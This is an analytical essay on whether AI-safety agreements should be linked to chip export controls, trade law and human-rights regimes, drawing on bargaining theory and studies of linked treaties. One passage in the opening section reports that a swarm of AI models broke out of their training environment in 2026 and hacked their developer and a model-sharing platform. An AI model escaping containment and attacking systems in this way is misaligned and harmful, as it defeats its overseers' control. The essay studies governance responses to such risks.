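# Linking AI Safety to Trade, Security and Human-Rights Regimes, or Keeping It Separate

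## What it means to link AI safety to another regime, and how to tell whether it helps

Governments that want to reduce the risk of disaster from advanced AI can negotiate about that risk alone or tie it to other issues, such as computer chip sales, market access or human rights protection. Scholars of international relations call the second approach issue linkage. They have argued for decades about whether it strengthens or weakens agreements, mostly on trade, the environment and labour standards, and in 2026 the question became a practical one for AI.

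The clearest case is a proposed exchange in which the United States would relax its restrictions on chip sales to China if Beijing promised stronger safety measures. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this bargain "chips for safety" and wants the United States to refuse it. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China in May 2026 that looser controls might be worth offering in return for a deal to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. They disagree partly about China and partly about what happens to a safety promise when it is made in exchange for something else.

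### The risk and three possible partners

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from advanced AI, through either misuse or loss of human control. Misuse means that someone uses a model to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon or mounting a very large cyberattack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Small versions of loss of control have already occurred. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. States have a reason to negotiate about these risks because, as Singer and Mallaby agree, the harm can spread beyond the country that built the model.

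In this field, a regime is the set of treaties, rules, bodies and habits that states use to govern one subject. The three regimes most likely to be linked to AI safety are trade, security and human rights.

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. They need no treaty, so Washington can tighten or lift its chip controls alone. Chris McGuire, who worked on the policy in the Biden White House, explains the legal basis for applying them to foreign companies in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*. Every advanced chip depends on American technology somewhere in its manufacture, so the United States claims authority over such chips even when a foreign company designs and makes them. According to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a rule of 16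 November 2026 went further by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a raised risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence to supply Chinese companies with large volumes of advanced computing power. Violators risk fines, the loss of their export privileges and, if they acted wilfully, up to twenty years in prison. These penalties depend on detecting violations, and McGuire concedes that smuggling and loopholes persist.

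In a trade agreement, each party opens its market to the others and expects comparable openings in return. The central text is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that believes another has broken the rules can take the case to a panel of trade specialists. If the panel agrees and the loser does not change its conduct, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with tariffs. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, which badly weakened this process because losing governments could stall a ruling by appealing to a body unable to sit. *Linkages* (Leebron, 2002) cites exceptions to the trade rules for measures "necessary" to protect public morals or human, animal or plant life or health, which a government may not use for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection. Another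 exception covers national security. A government that blocked a foreign AI service on safety grounds would probably have to rely on exceptions like these.

Human-rights law consists mainly of duties that a state owes to individuals, including its own citizens. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, protects rights including life, privacy and free expression. A committee of independent experts examines reports from the parties and, where a state has accepted the procedure, complaints from individuals. The committee cannot compel a government to do anything, but some regional courts have more power. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, issues binding judgments and can order a state to compensate a victim. Not all the countries that matter most for AI have joined the Covenant. The United States ratified it in 1992, while China signed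 it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The duty to protect life plausibly extends to foreseeable mass harm from AI. But human-rights law also covers surveillance, discrimination and censorship, so its institutions would have to divide their attention between these issues and AI safety.

### Forms of linkage

*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) describes linkage as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. The United States would be doing this if it released chip licences only after China had made safety tests compulsory. By contrast, Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a social media account with ties to Chinese state television demanded that the United States prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before AI talks with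 Washington could take place. This is ordinary reciprocity rather than linkage, because it ties AI safety to AI safety and involves no other regime.

Linkage is tactical when the issues have no intrinsic connection and a negotiator joins them for advantage. For example, the United States might cut tariffs on Chinese furniture in return for tests of Chinese AI models, though the furniture trade has no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The tariff cut would be a side payment, a concession on one issue to win a reluctant party's agreement on another.

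Linkage is substantive when the outcome on one issue affects the other. A treaty that limited the size of AI training runs might have to include a register of chips, because inspectors could not check the limit without knowing where the chips are. Leebron, drawing on the political scientist Kenneth Oye, makes a similar distinction between negotiators who construct a connection and those who point to one that already exists.

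Trading chips for safety commitments fits neither description well. The connection is real, because chips affect how powerful a model a country can build. But receiving chips does not make it easier for a country to keep a promise to test its models, and it might well give the country more models to test. Views about which issues are really connected also change over time. Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that changes in knowledge and goals lead states to redefine issues, and therefore the links they make between them. The chip controls illustrate this. McGuire recalls that officials in 2021 and 2022 were acting on the theory that models would become much stronger as developers used more computing power, which few people outside the AI laboratories then took for granted.

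In enforcement linkage, a state punishes a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. For example, the United States could cancel chip licences if China released a model that had failed an agreed test of whether it helps people develop bioweapons. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related arrangement in which a worldwide network of AI safety institutes would decide whether a model is safe, and control over computing power would make developers cooperate with the institutes.

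States nest an issue when they place its rules inside a broader regime, the host regime, whose principles and procedures those rules must then follow. If a digital-trade agreement contained a clause on AI safety tests, a country could demand the tests only in ways that the agreement's trade rules allow, and a trade panel might make the final ruling on what those rules allow. *Nested Institutions* distinguishes nesting from a looser arrangement in which organisations deal with related activities but remain separate.

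Forum shifting means moving an issue to a different body in the hope of a better result. A government that disliked strict testing rules in a club of safety institutes might take the subject to a body whose members care more about access to AI than about its dangers. This is easiest in a regime complex, where several regimes overlap and none ranks above the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI to end up with one. It sees advantages in this, since different bodies can take on different tasks with different members, and states can make progress without a treaty. It also warns of gaps, incoherence and more room for "forum shopping". Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, argues that the effect of forum shopping depends on how much the institutions differ. Where they can substitute for one another, he expects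 it to reduce the policy change they bring about.

Parallel tracks are talks on two issues that run over the same period, with neither a condition of the other. Officials could discuss AI incidents in the morning and chip licences in the afternoon, and a dispute over licences would not undo an agreement on incidents.

Parallel talks are easy to mistake for linkage, because two issues can share negotiators and a calendar without depending on each other. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their consultations on economic and trade issues in September 2026. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed that month to set up a formal AI dialogue. Neither fact shows that progress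 on AI depended on progress in trade.

A better clue is whether trouble on one track disrupts the other. The chip rule of 16 November came two days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, the two leaders still agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This looks more like parallel tracks than linkage. But it is a single episode, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, so they gave up little by going ahead with it.

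One side may also try to link issues that the other wants to keep separate. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted to discuss export controls. Some policies put the issues on parallel tracks but share the motive of linkage, because they use one issue as leverage on the other. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a dialogue on safety alone, together with "maximum pressure" through tighter chip controls to change what Beijing will eventually accept on safety.

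### Four tests

Dilution here means a loss in the precision, priority, enforcement or durability of safety commitments that results from linkage. Showing that linkage caused the loss is difficult, because the right comparison is with what the same governments would have agreed to without the link, which may be nothing. A vague sentence on AI safety in a trade agreement is dilution if a strong treaty was within reach, but a small gain if the alternative was no agreement on AI safety. Four tests make this comparison easier.

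**Precision and priority.** A precise commitment specifies who must do what, and when. For example, it might require developers to test, before release, whether models above a certain size can help with bioweapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the term both leaders had adopted for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so each government can decide for itself when to use the channel. Priority determines which aim prevails when two conflict. If safety appears in an agreement only as an exception to free trade, a government that invokes the exception must justify doing so, and free trade takes priority if the justification fails.

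**Who joins.** A link can bring in states that would otherwise stay out. Leebron observes that many members of the trade regime would not have taken part in its agreement on services without linkage. A link can also keep states out or start new disputes. He notes that to put human rights into trade law, governments would have to agree on which rights are fundamental enough to include, a question they can avoid while the two regimes stay separate. In AI, which states join matters more than how many, because an agreement without the United States or China would leave out the builders of the most advanced systems. The US government has also made clear that it would not welcome some hosts. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

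**Whether a breach has consequences** depends on whether anybody would detect it, who could punish it, and whether that party would want to. If the United States cancelled chip licences over a broken safety promise, for example, American chipmakers would lose those sales and would presumably object. A mild penalty that reliably follows a breach deters more than a severe one that nobody is willing to impose.

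One test of a link is whether the safety work would survive a quarrel over the linked issue. If China tests its models only because it receives chips in return, it loses its reason to test when Washington next tightens export controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, raises a related worry that safety work requires a sustained desire to solve the problem and will fail as a "half-hearted concession" to another country. He prefers what he calls AI safety in parallel, in which each government acts for its own security whatever the other does. The 2024 joint statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons was somewhat like this. As MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe it in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its restraint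 depend on the other's.

A package can pass one test and fail another. Sheehan's approach should survive a quarrel between governments because there is no bargain to collapse, but without a bargain it also has no penalty for a government that neglects safety. A deal that trades chips for safety commitments might secure a Chinese signature that nothing else would, but only until the next dispute about chips. A safety clause in a trade agreement could be backed by a dispute panel but rank below market access. These results can't be added up in a common unit, and a reader who fears an early catastrophe may reasonably weigh them differently from one who expects decades of negotiation.

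### The evidence and its weak points

Five kinds of evidence bear on these tests. One is bargaining theory, which describes when a link should help or harm. For example, *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) presents a model of trade and cross-border pollution in which requiring the parties to negotiate both issues together makes cooperation more viable in some cases but not others. The conclusions of such models depend on assumptions about what the parties want, and nobody knows with much confidence what Washington and Beijing want.

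Statistical studies compare many agreements that have links with many that lack them. Their main difficulty is selection, because governments choose when to link and may do so where agreement was already likely or unusually hard. Histories of earlier linkages, such as those between trade law and medicine patents or the environment, can trace a commitment through years of disputes and show how it gained or lost force. There are few such histories, and none concerns a technology that changes as fast as AI or that two rival powers dominate to the same degree.

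The record of AI diplomacy and law is the most direct evidence, but also the most recent. Much of it consists of official statements and press reports about private talks, which make motives hard to judge, and most of the new rules have not yet been tested by a serious breach. The last kind of evidence measures attention by counting how often catastrophic risk appears in speeches, declarations and news coverage when other subjects are added to the agenda. These counts are a poor guide to how much effort a government puts into addressing that risk.

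## What bargaining theory predicts

Two governments can each want something the other could give, yet have no single issue on which both would gain. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modelled what happens when such governments put two issues into one agreement. Their models show how linking issues can produce a safety agreement that one side would otherwise refuse to sign, and how it can end cooperation that was working well on its own.

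### How a second issue makes a deal possible

Suppose country A worries about catastrophic AI risk more than country B does, and B wants advanced chips whose export A controls. A would gain 6 from a pact on safety testing, but B would lose 2 because its companies would have to run the tests and delay some products. If A relaxed its chip controls, A would lose 3 and B would gain 5. The numbers are illustrative and are relative to having no agreement.

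| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pact | +6 | −2 |
| Relaxed chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

B refuses the safety pact if it is offered alone, and A refuses to relax its controls without getting the pact in return. A package of both leaves each country 3 better off, so both sign. A could instead pay B 3 in cash for the pact, leaving A 3 better off and B 1 better off. But *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) observes that governments rarely make such payments, and a concession on another issue takes the place of money.

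Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the economics of exchange to cases like this. They thought that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time were instead meant to extend a country's bargaining power from an issue where it was strong to other issues. In the example, A might threaten to tighten its controls further unless B signed the safety pact. Tighter controls would leave B worse off by 5, and signing by only 2, so B would sign. But B would still be worse off than before the talks, and would have good reason to drop the pact once it could get chips elsewhere.

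An extra issue can also destroy a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied the effects of adding or removing issues or parties in a negotiation. These changes can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, meaning the deals that every party prefers to no deal, but they can also shrink or eliminate it. Suppose A's parliament insists on a human-rights clause worth 1 to A and −4 to B. The package is now worth 4 to A and −1 to B, so B rejects a deal it would have accepted without the clause.

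Whether the issues belong together also affects what a package can achieve. Besides tactical and substantive linkage, Haas described fragmented linkage, in which governments group issues around a shared goal before they agree on how the issues are connected. He also reported the political scientist Robert Rothstein's view that a United Nations programme covering many commodities was essentially a tactical package that held together a diverse coalition of developing countries. The fund that governments agreed on differed from the proposal that had tied the commodities together.

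Scholars can disagree about whether a particular package makes sense. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes and rejects Haas's complaint that the United Nations talks on the oceans were a "premature" package of subjects with little in common except the water. The talks produced a convention in 1982, though the United States stayed out, largely because of the rules on seabed mining. A treaty on "AI" could invite the same complaint, since job losses, faked videos and bioweapons may have little in common except the technology.

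Now suppose B keeps its promise in the chips-for-safety package only with probability p, while A's chips arrive for certain. A's expected gain from the safety pact is then 6p, and A accepts the package only if 6p is at least 3, so p must be at least 0.5. B has a reason to cheat, because it gains 5 rather than 3 if it takes the chips and skips the tests. The value of p therefore depends on what happens to B after a breach.

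### Using one issue to enforce another

No world government can compel states to keep their promises, so an agreement lasts only while each party expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Theorists usually study this with a repeated game, in which the same two countries face the same choice every period. A country that cheats gains G once. The other country then stops cooperating for good, and the cheater loses L in every later period.

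How much those later losses matter depends on d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to the present one. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 2005, includes in this number both a government's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. The future losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which equals L × d/(1 − d). Cooperation holds if

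d/(1 − d) × L ≥ G.

With d = 0.5, the multiplier d/(1 − d) is 1, so a country compares L with G. Suppose that on trade the loss is 4 and the gain from cheating is 2, so cooperation holds with 2 to spare. On safety, the loss is only 1 and the gain is 3, so cooperation fails. The punishment on safety is plausibly weak because a government that responded to a skipped safety test by skipping its own tests would endanger itself.

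Under enforcement linkage, a breach on either issue ends cooperation on both. A country that cheats on one will therefore cheat on the other, since the punishment is the same. It gains 5 and loses 5 per period, and cooperation just holds because the spare 2 on trade offsets the shortfall of 2 on safety.

If the per-period loss from a trade rupture falls from 4 to 3, perhaps because the country has found other suppliers, the pooled loss is 4 against a gain of 5, and both agreements collapse. The trade agreement would have survived on its own, since a loss of 3 still exceeds a gain of 2. Linking the two therefore ends the trade agreement without saving the safety agreement.

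A change in d can do the same damage. With the original losses and gains, the outcomes are as follows.

| Value of d | Two separate agreements | One linked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Both fail | Both fail |
| From 1/3 to just under 0.5 | Trade holds, safety fails | Both fail |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.75 | Trade holds, safety fails | Both hold |
| 0.75 or more | Both hold | Both hold |

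Linkage therefore helps only in a middle range of d. Very patient governments do not need it, and it does harm when governments are somewhat impatient. A government that expects to lose office soon, or believes that a few years will decide the competition in AI, will act as if d were low. Governments that knew all the numbers would avoid linking where it would destroy trade cooperation. The danger is that they misjudge the numbers, or that the numbers change after the parties have signed.

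The same analysis applies to the chips-for-safety package if A ships chips and B runs tests in every period. Each country gains 3 per period while the deal lasts. B can make a one-time gain of 2 by skipping the tests, so it cooperates if d is at least 0.4. A can save 3 by withholding the chips, so it cooperates only if d is at least 0.5. A wants safety more, but it also has the stronger temptation to cheat. Chips keep working for years after they arrive, so A would lose much of its leverage by shipping a large stock at once instead of in instalments.

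Limão describes a 1994 model by Cesar and de Zeeuw that resembles this package because the two countries value different issues. If they can retaliate only on the issue where a breach occurred, they cannot sustain cooperation on either. Linking the issues makes cooperation possible on both, since each country gives up something it cares about less in exchange for what it wants. Limão objects that the result depends on countries not cooperating without the link, whereas governments almost always manage some cooperation on trade.

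### When pooling adds strength

Linking issues may also change nothing. Conconi discusses a 1990 result by Bernheim and Whinston, who studied firms that collude in several markets at once. Applied to governments, it implies that enforcement linkage achieves nothing when the countries are alike and the issues are alike and independent, because linking raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment in the same proportion. For example, if a government gains 3 by cheating on either issue and loses 1 from the punishment, cooperation fails on each issue separately. It also fails when the issues are linked, because the gain is then 6 and the loss 2.

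Limão modelled linkage between two different issues, trade and pollution. In his model, two countries trade with each other and choose their tariffs and their taxes on polluting production. When governments are too impatient to sustain the ideal policies, they cooperate as far as the threat of retaliation allows, so there is no spare enforcement power in trade to support higher pollution taxes. If the two policies are independent, linkage can then only move enforcement from one issue to the other. Where tariffs are closer to the ideal than pollution taxes, linkage raises both pollution taxes and tariffs. Limão calls this reallocation. He cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992) in which cooperation similarly rose in one market and fell in the other when participants dealt with each other in two markets instead of one.

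By the same logic, a link should help AI safety when safety is less well enforced than the issue it is linked to. The link could weaken a safety agreement that was already working if governments used the threat of ending it to preserve a less stable trade deal. Reallocation also hurts some groups, such as exporters who face the higher tariffs, and Limão expects them to oppose the link even if their country benefits overall.

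Under narrower conditions, linkage increases cooperation on both issues, which Limão calls the creation of enforcement. This happens when a higher tariff makes a pollution tax more worthwhile and vice versa, because a country that cheats on both policies then gains less than the sum of the gains from cheating on each separately. In his model, the pollution must cross borders, governments must care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports must not have much political power. Catastrophic AI risk crosses borders, but it is uncertain how much weight governments give it. Limão doubts that linkage would create enforcement for poor countries that put little weight on pollution, and the same doubt would apply to a government that put little weight on AI risk.

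Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* (1999) finds that linkage adds enforcement power when issues are substitutes and reduces it when they are complements. Limão's favourable case involves policies that he calls complements, but the two results differ mostly in vocabulary. Limão applies the term to tariffs and taxes. In that case, lowering a tariff makes a higher pollution tax less valuable, so cooperation on one issue partly replaces cooperation on the other, which is close to what Spagnolo means by substitutes.

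Chips and shared safety research would be substitutes in Spagnolo's sense if a country could cope with losing either one but would suffer badly from losing both. A threat to end both would then be stronger than the sum of two separate threats. Chips and research would be complements if the research was useful only to a country with enough chips to build advanced models. A country that had already lost the chips would then lose little more by losing the research. Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to delegate complementary issues to different independent agencies, which is an argument for keeping them separate.

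### Who joins, and in what order

Maggi's 2016 survey of this literature, which Conconi summarises, distinguishes enforcement linkage from two other forms. In negotiation linkage, governments settle several issues in one bargain. In participation linkage, they use sanctions in one area to persuade other countries to join an agreement in another. Swapping chips for safety tests is negotiation linkage, even if a breach on one issue carries no penalty on the other.

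Participation linkage is meant to deal with free riding. Every country benefits if others prevent an AI disaster, whether or not it helps pay for prevention, but a group of countries can deny outsiders chips and market access. Climate clubs, whose members would put tariffs on goods from non-members, are based on the same idea.

In Conconi and Perroni's model of trade and pollution, a compulsory tie between the two issues is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the trade stakes and outsiders can free-ride on partial agreements. When compliance is expensive and countries gain little from free riding, a tie can lead them to stay out of both the trade and environmental agreements. A country with its own chip industry might likewise stay out of a tied AI agreement if it saw safety rules as a threat to its AI companies.

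The order of negotiations can change each side's bargaining power. Conconi describes a 2000 model by Copeland in which countries that export polluting goods want a binding free-trade deal before any talks about global pollution. Free trade commits them to pollute more, which strengthens their position in the later talks. By the same reasoning, B would want to secure its chip supplies before discussing safety, and A would want to settle both together.

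A country that offers access as a reward has a motive to keep access scarce. In a 2007 model by Limão, a large country gives a small one lower tariffs in return for cooperation on labour or environmental standards. The large country may then raise its tariffs on other countries to make the lower tariffs more valuable to the small one. A government that used chip licences in this way might keep its controls on third countries tighter than security required.

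Governments also have to agree to link the issues, though many models assume that the link already exists. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2003) examine when countries would vote to link two issues before negotiating on either. A link that would strengthen safety will not be adopted if the countries that have to approve it would do better without it.

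### Merging regimes and nesting one inside another

A lasting link usually needs institutions, and governments must decide whether the same institutions should cover both issues. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, assume that states disagree about the importance of cooperation on each issue. In their theory, the choice between shared and separate institutions depends on spillovers between the issues. A spillover is positive when cooperation on one issue helps states pursue their aims on the other, and negative when it hinders them.

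Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative spillovers push states towards merging regimes. A state already enjoys the benefit of a positive spillover while the regimes stay separate. A state whose aims are suffering from another regime's rules has more reason to want a say in them.

The ozone and climate treaties offer an example of a negative spillover. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments eventually amended the Protocol to phase these gases down. They did not have to merge the ozone and climate regimes, which shows that governments can address a negative spillover with a much smaller change than full integration.

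More trade in chips may have a negative spillover on safety, because more companies and governments could then build dangerous models. On this theory, states that fear those models would press for a say over chip rules. Shared research on testing models looks more like a positive spillover, since it could also give exporters a common standard, and states could leave it to a separate body. The theory only predicts what states will choose, and that choice may not strengthen safety rules.

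States can also nest one regime inside another, an arrangement that *Nested Institutions* compares to Russian dolls. Its example, from the political scientist Vinod Aggarwal, is the rules on textiles and clothing within the GATT. The GATT generally discouraged both quotas and discrimination between members, but from 1974 to 1994 a special arrangement let importing countries set textile quotas for individual suppliers. When governments created the WTO, they agreed to phase out the remaining quotas by 2005, bringing textiles back in line with the GATT's principles. An AI safety clause that restricted trade might face similar pressure to conform to the general trade rules over time, even if negotiators initially allowed an exception for it.

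A powerful host regime, such as the WTO, can also influence treaties outside it. Cihon and colleagues report that fear of a clash with WTO rules led negotiators of environmental treaties to avoid trade measures. Negotiators of an AI safety treaty who expected a similar conflict might leave out useful enforcement measures before anyone had brought a case.

### What a package costs

Linking issues gives governments more to negotiate, and Conconi suggests that the resulting delays help explain why they link issues more often in regional agreements than in worldwide ones. Carraro and Marchiori point out that the first to make the case for linkage, Sebenius and the team of Tollison and Willett, also warned about these transaction costs. Conconi also mentions political scientists who argue, more harshly, that linkage tends to produce broad, symbolic statements with little substance. That outcome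 would dilute commitments on AI safety.

A package also needs approval from more bodies. A modest agreement on safety tests might require the consent of two, such as a science ministry and a security council. Adding chips could bring in a commerce ministry and a legislature. If each body independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 64 per cent with two bodies and 41 per cent with four. These figures are only illustrative, because in practice the bodies' decisions would affect one another.

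Domestic politics can also strengthen a package. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) adds domestic players to the repeated game. If breaking a promise at home would end cooperation abroad, and vice versa, each bargain can protect the other. But the same link lets failure spread, so if a legislature cut a safety institute's funding, for example, the chip deal abroad could also fail.

A party that dislikes the terms on one issue can also threaten to stop cooperating on the other. Once B's safety tests depend on chips, B can threaten to stop testing whenever it wants a larger shipment, even if its complaint has nothing to do with safety. A can likewise withhold licences to win an unrelated trade concession. Tollison and Willett saw this transfer of bargaining power from one issue to another in most proposals of their day, and the link makes it easier for both sides.

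Hidden information may be the most serious problem with linkage for AI safety in particular. Neither government can observe how much the other values an agreement, and Sebenius lists such information needs among the reasons a promising linkage may disappoint. Suppose B fears AI accidents too, so that the safety pact is worth +1 to B and not −2. B would sign it without a reward. But if A is known to offer chips in exchange for safety commitments, B does better to hide its concern and wait for an offer. A government that might get a reward can therefore appear more reluctant than it is, and may even delay safety work at home to avoid revealing its concern.

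### Applying the theory to AI institutions

AI governance researchers have used many of these ideas to ask how many institutions should govern AI. Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as putting an issue under a single umbrella body, and they draw lessons from earlier regimes. Centralisation is a separate choice from linkage, since a central body could deal only with catastrophic risk and have no tie to trade. Cihon and colleagues mention a body limited to high-risk uses of AI as one possible design.

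They argue that a single body would have more political weight, and that poorer countries and civil society groups could take part without sending people to dozens of meetings. Separate institutions would also have to compete for the same few technical experts. But they warn that a central body would take a long time to set up and might adapt badly afterwards, and that a public failure could discredit better proposals. Companies would find a single body easier to lobby, although fragmentation also favours powerful states, which can afford to send delegates to every forum.

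Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks to show how slow large negotiations have become. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and created the WTO, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. The later round also covered services, investment and intellectual property, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more countries from that of more issues. It also doesn't show that a narrower round would have achieved as much.

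Cihon and colleagues are also concerned about the trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how strict its rules are. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues therefore see some merit in splitting a subject into smaller treaties. If military AI had separate agreements on testing, liability and permitted uses, a powerful state could sign one while rejecting the others. They conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

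The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 proposal for a regime complex leans further towards separate bodies. It divides the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. As in the first example above, many countries want access to AI, and some countries with advanced AI want security from them. If different institutions with different members handle the two, negotiators lose an obvious place to exchange one for the other.

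The Carnegie paper itself cites cyberspace governance as a warning, because rivalry among the major powers left it extremely fragmented. It recommends that countries agree on shared principles early so that the separate institutions complement one another. Governments that disagree about the purpose of AI rules may find such principles as hard to negotiate as a treaty. Where they share a narrow aim, such as keeping bioweapons from terrorists, separate bodies have a better chance of working towards it without a formal link.

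### What the models cannot settle

Changing the assumed payoffs can reverse these results. If A valued the safety pact at 2.5 instead of 6, the package would leave A worse off, and A would refuse it. The true value depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates of that differ very widely. A government's view can also change within months, after a frightening incident or a change of leadership.

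The examples also treat the two issues as independent, but chips and safety are linked. Suppose the extra chips let B build more dangerous models, and this lowered A's payoff by a further 4. The package would then be worth −1 to A even if B kept every promise. Whether the added danger is that large is a technical question about the models and the tests, and it can't be answered with bargaining theory.

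The threat of punishment also deters only deliberate breaches. A government may lose control of an AI system while trying to follow the rules. If that causes a catastrophe, cancelling chip licences afterwards does not undo the harm.

A reluctant country could meet the terms of an agreement and still provide little safety. It could run every required test but choose easy versions and assign its weakest staff. If this work delivered less than half of the expected benefit, A would lose from the exchange, just as it does when p is below 0.5, but A might never find a breach to punish. Chips are therefore better exchanged for things an outsider can check, such as a register of data centres or access for inspectors, than for careful research on how to keep AI systems under control.

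## What statistical studies of linked agreements find

Researchers can test the predictions of bargaining theory by comparing how governments acted in cases with and without a link. There are far too few AI agreements to compare this way, so the evidence comes from military alliances, farm trade, human rights and forests.

### Why linked agreements can look better than they are

Governments choose which conditions to accept, and those that already intend to meet a condition accept it most readily. This causes selection bias, meaning that governments with linked agreements differed from those without them before the link could have had any effect.

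Suppose a large economy offers 100 countries better market access if they test advanced AI models before release. Half of them plan to run such tests anyway, and the offer changes no country's behaviour.

| | Countries that plan to test | Countries that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 50 | 50 |
| Number that accept the condition | 40 | 10 |
| Share that later test, whether or not they accepted | 90% | 20% |

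Of the 50 countries that accept the condition, 38 (76 per cent) go on to test. Of the 50 that refuse, 17 (34 per cent) do. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would credit the condition with a gain of 42 percentage points, although it had no effect.

The false gain disappears if the researcher compares countries with the same intentions, since in both groups 90 per cent of the countries that planned to test do so. Researchers try to do this by matching each linked case with an unlinked case that resembles it. They can't observe intentions directly, so they match on things they can measure, such as how democratic a country is. Any difference in intentions that these measures miss will still distort the result.

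Selection can also hide a real effect. If the large economy imposed conditions only on countries it distrusted, the linked group would contain more of the likely offenders, so conditions that worked might appear to have no effect.

Another problem is that failed talks rarely leave a treaty for researchers to count. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, collected failed talks by the United States and Canada and found that 33 per cent of investment treaty negotiations and 50 per cent of preferential trade agreement negotiations ended without a deal. A researcher who looked only at signed agreements would miss every case in which a government offered a link and was turned down.

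### Getting to a signature

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, dealt with this problem by searching diplomatic histories for European alliance talks that had failed and combining them with an existing database of alliance treaties. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 127 ended without an alliance. He then looked for talks in which one side had also offered cooperation on trade. Governments usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is probably a deliberate link.

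In the main estimate, from Poast's dissertation *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, offering to include trade in alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points after matching.

That figure is probably too high. Historians may have failed to record some trade offers, especially in talks that failed, and omitting those offers would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with the data fell to 23 points. The estimate also rests on very few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a recorded trade offer, and not all of those came after 1860. Diplomats may also be more willing to add trade to the talks when an alliance already looks likely, and matching can only partly correct for this.

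Between 1815 and 1859, a trade offer appears instead to have lowered the probability of an alliance by 51 percentage points, though the sample is so small that the size of this effect is unreliable. A plausible reason for the difference is that free-trade agreements became an accepted part of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860. Before then, many governments suspected that open trade mainly served British interests, and a link is unlikely to persuade a government that does not want what the other side is offering.

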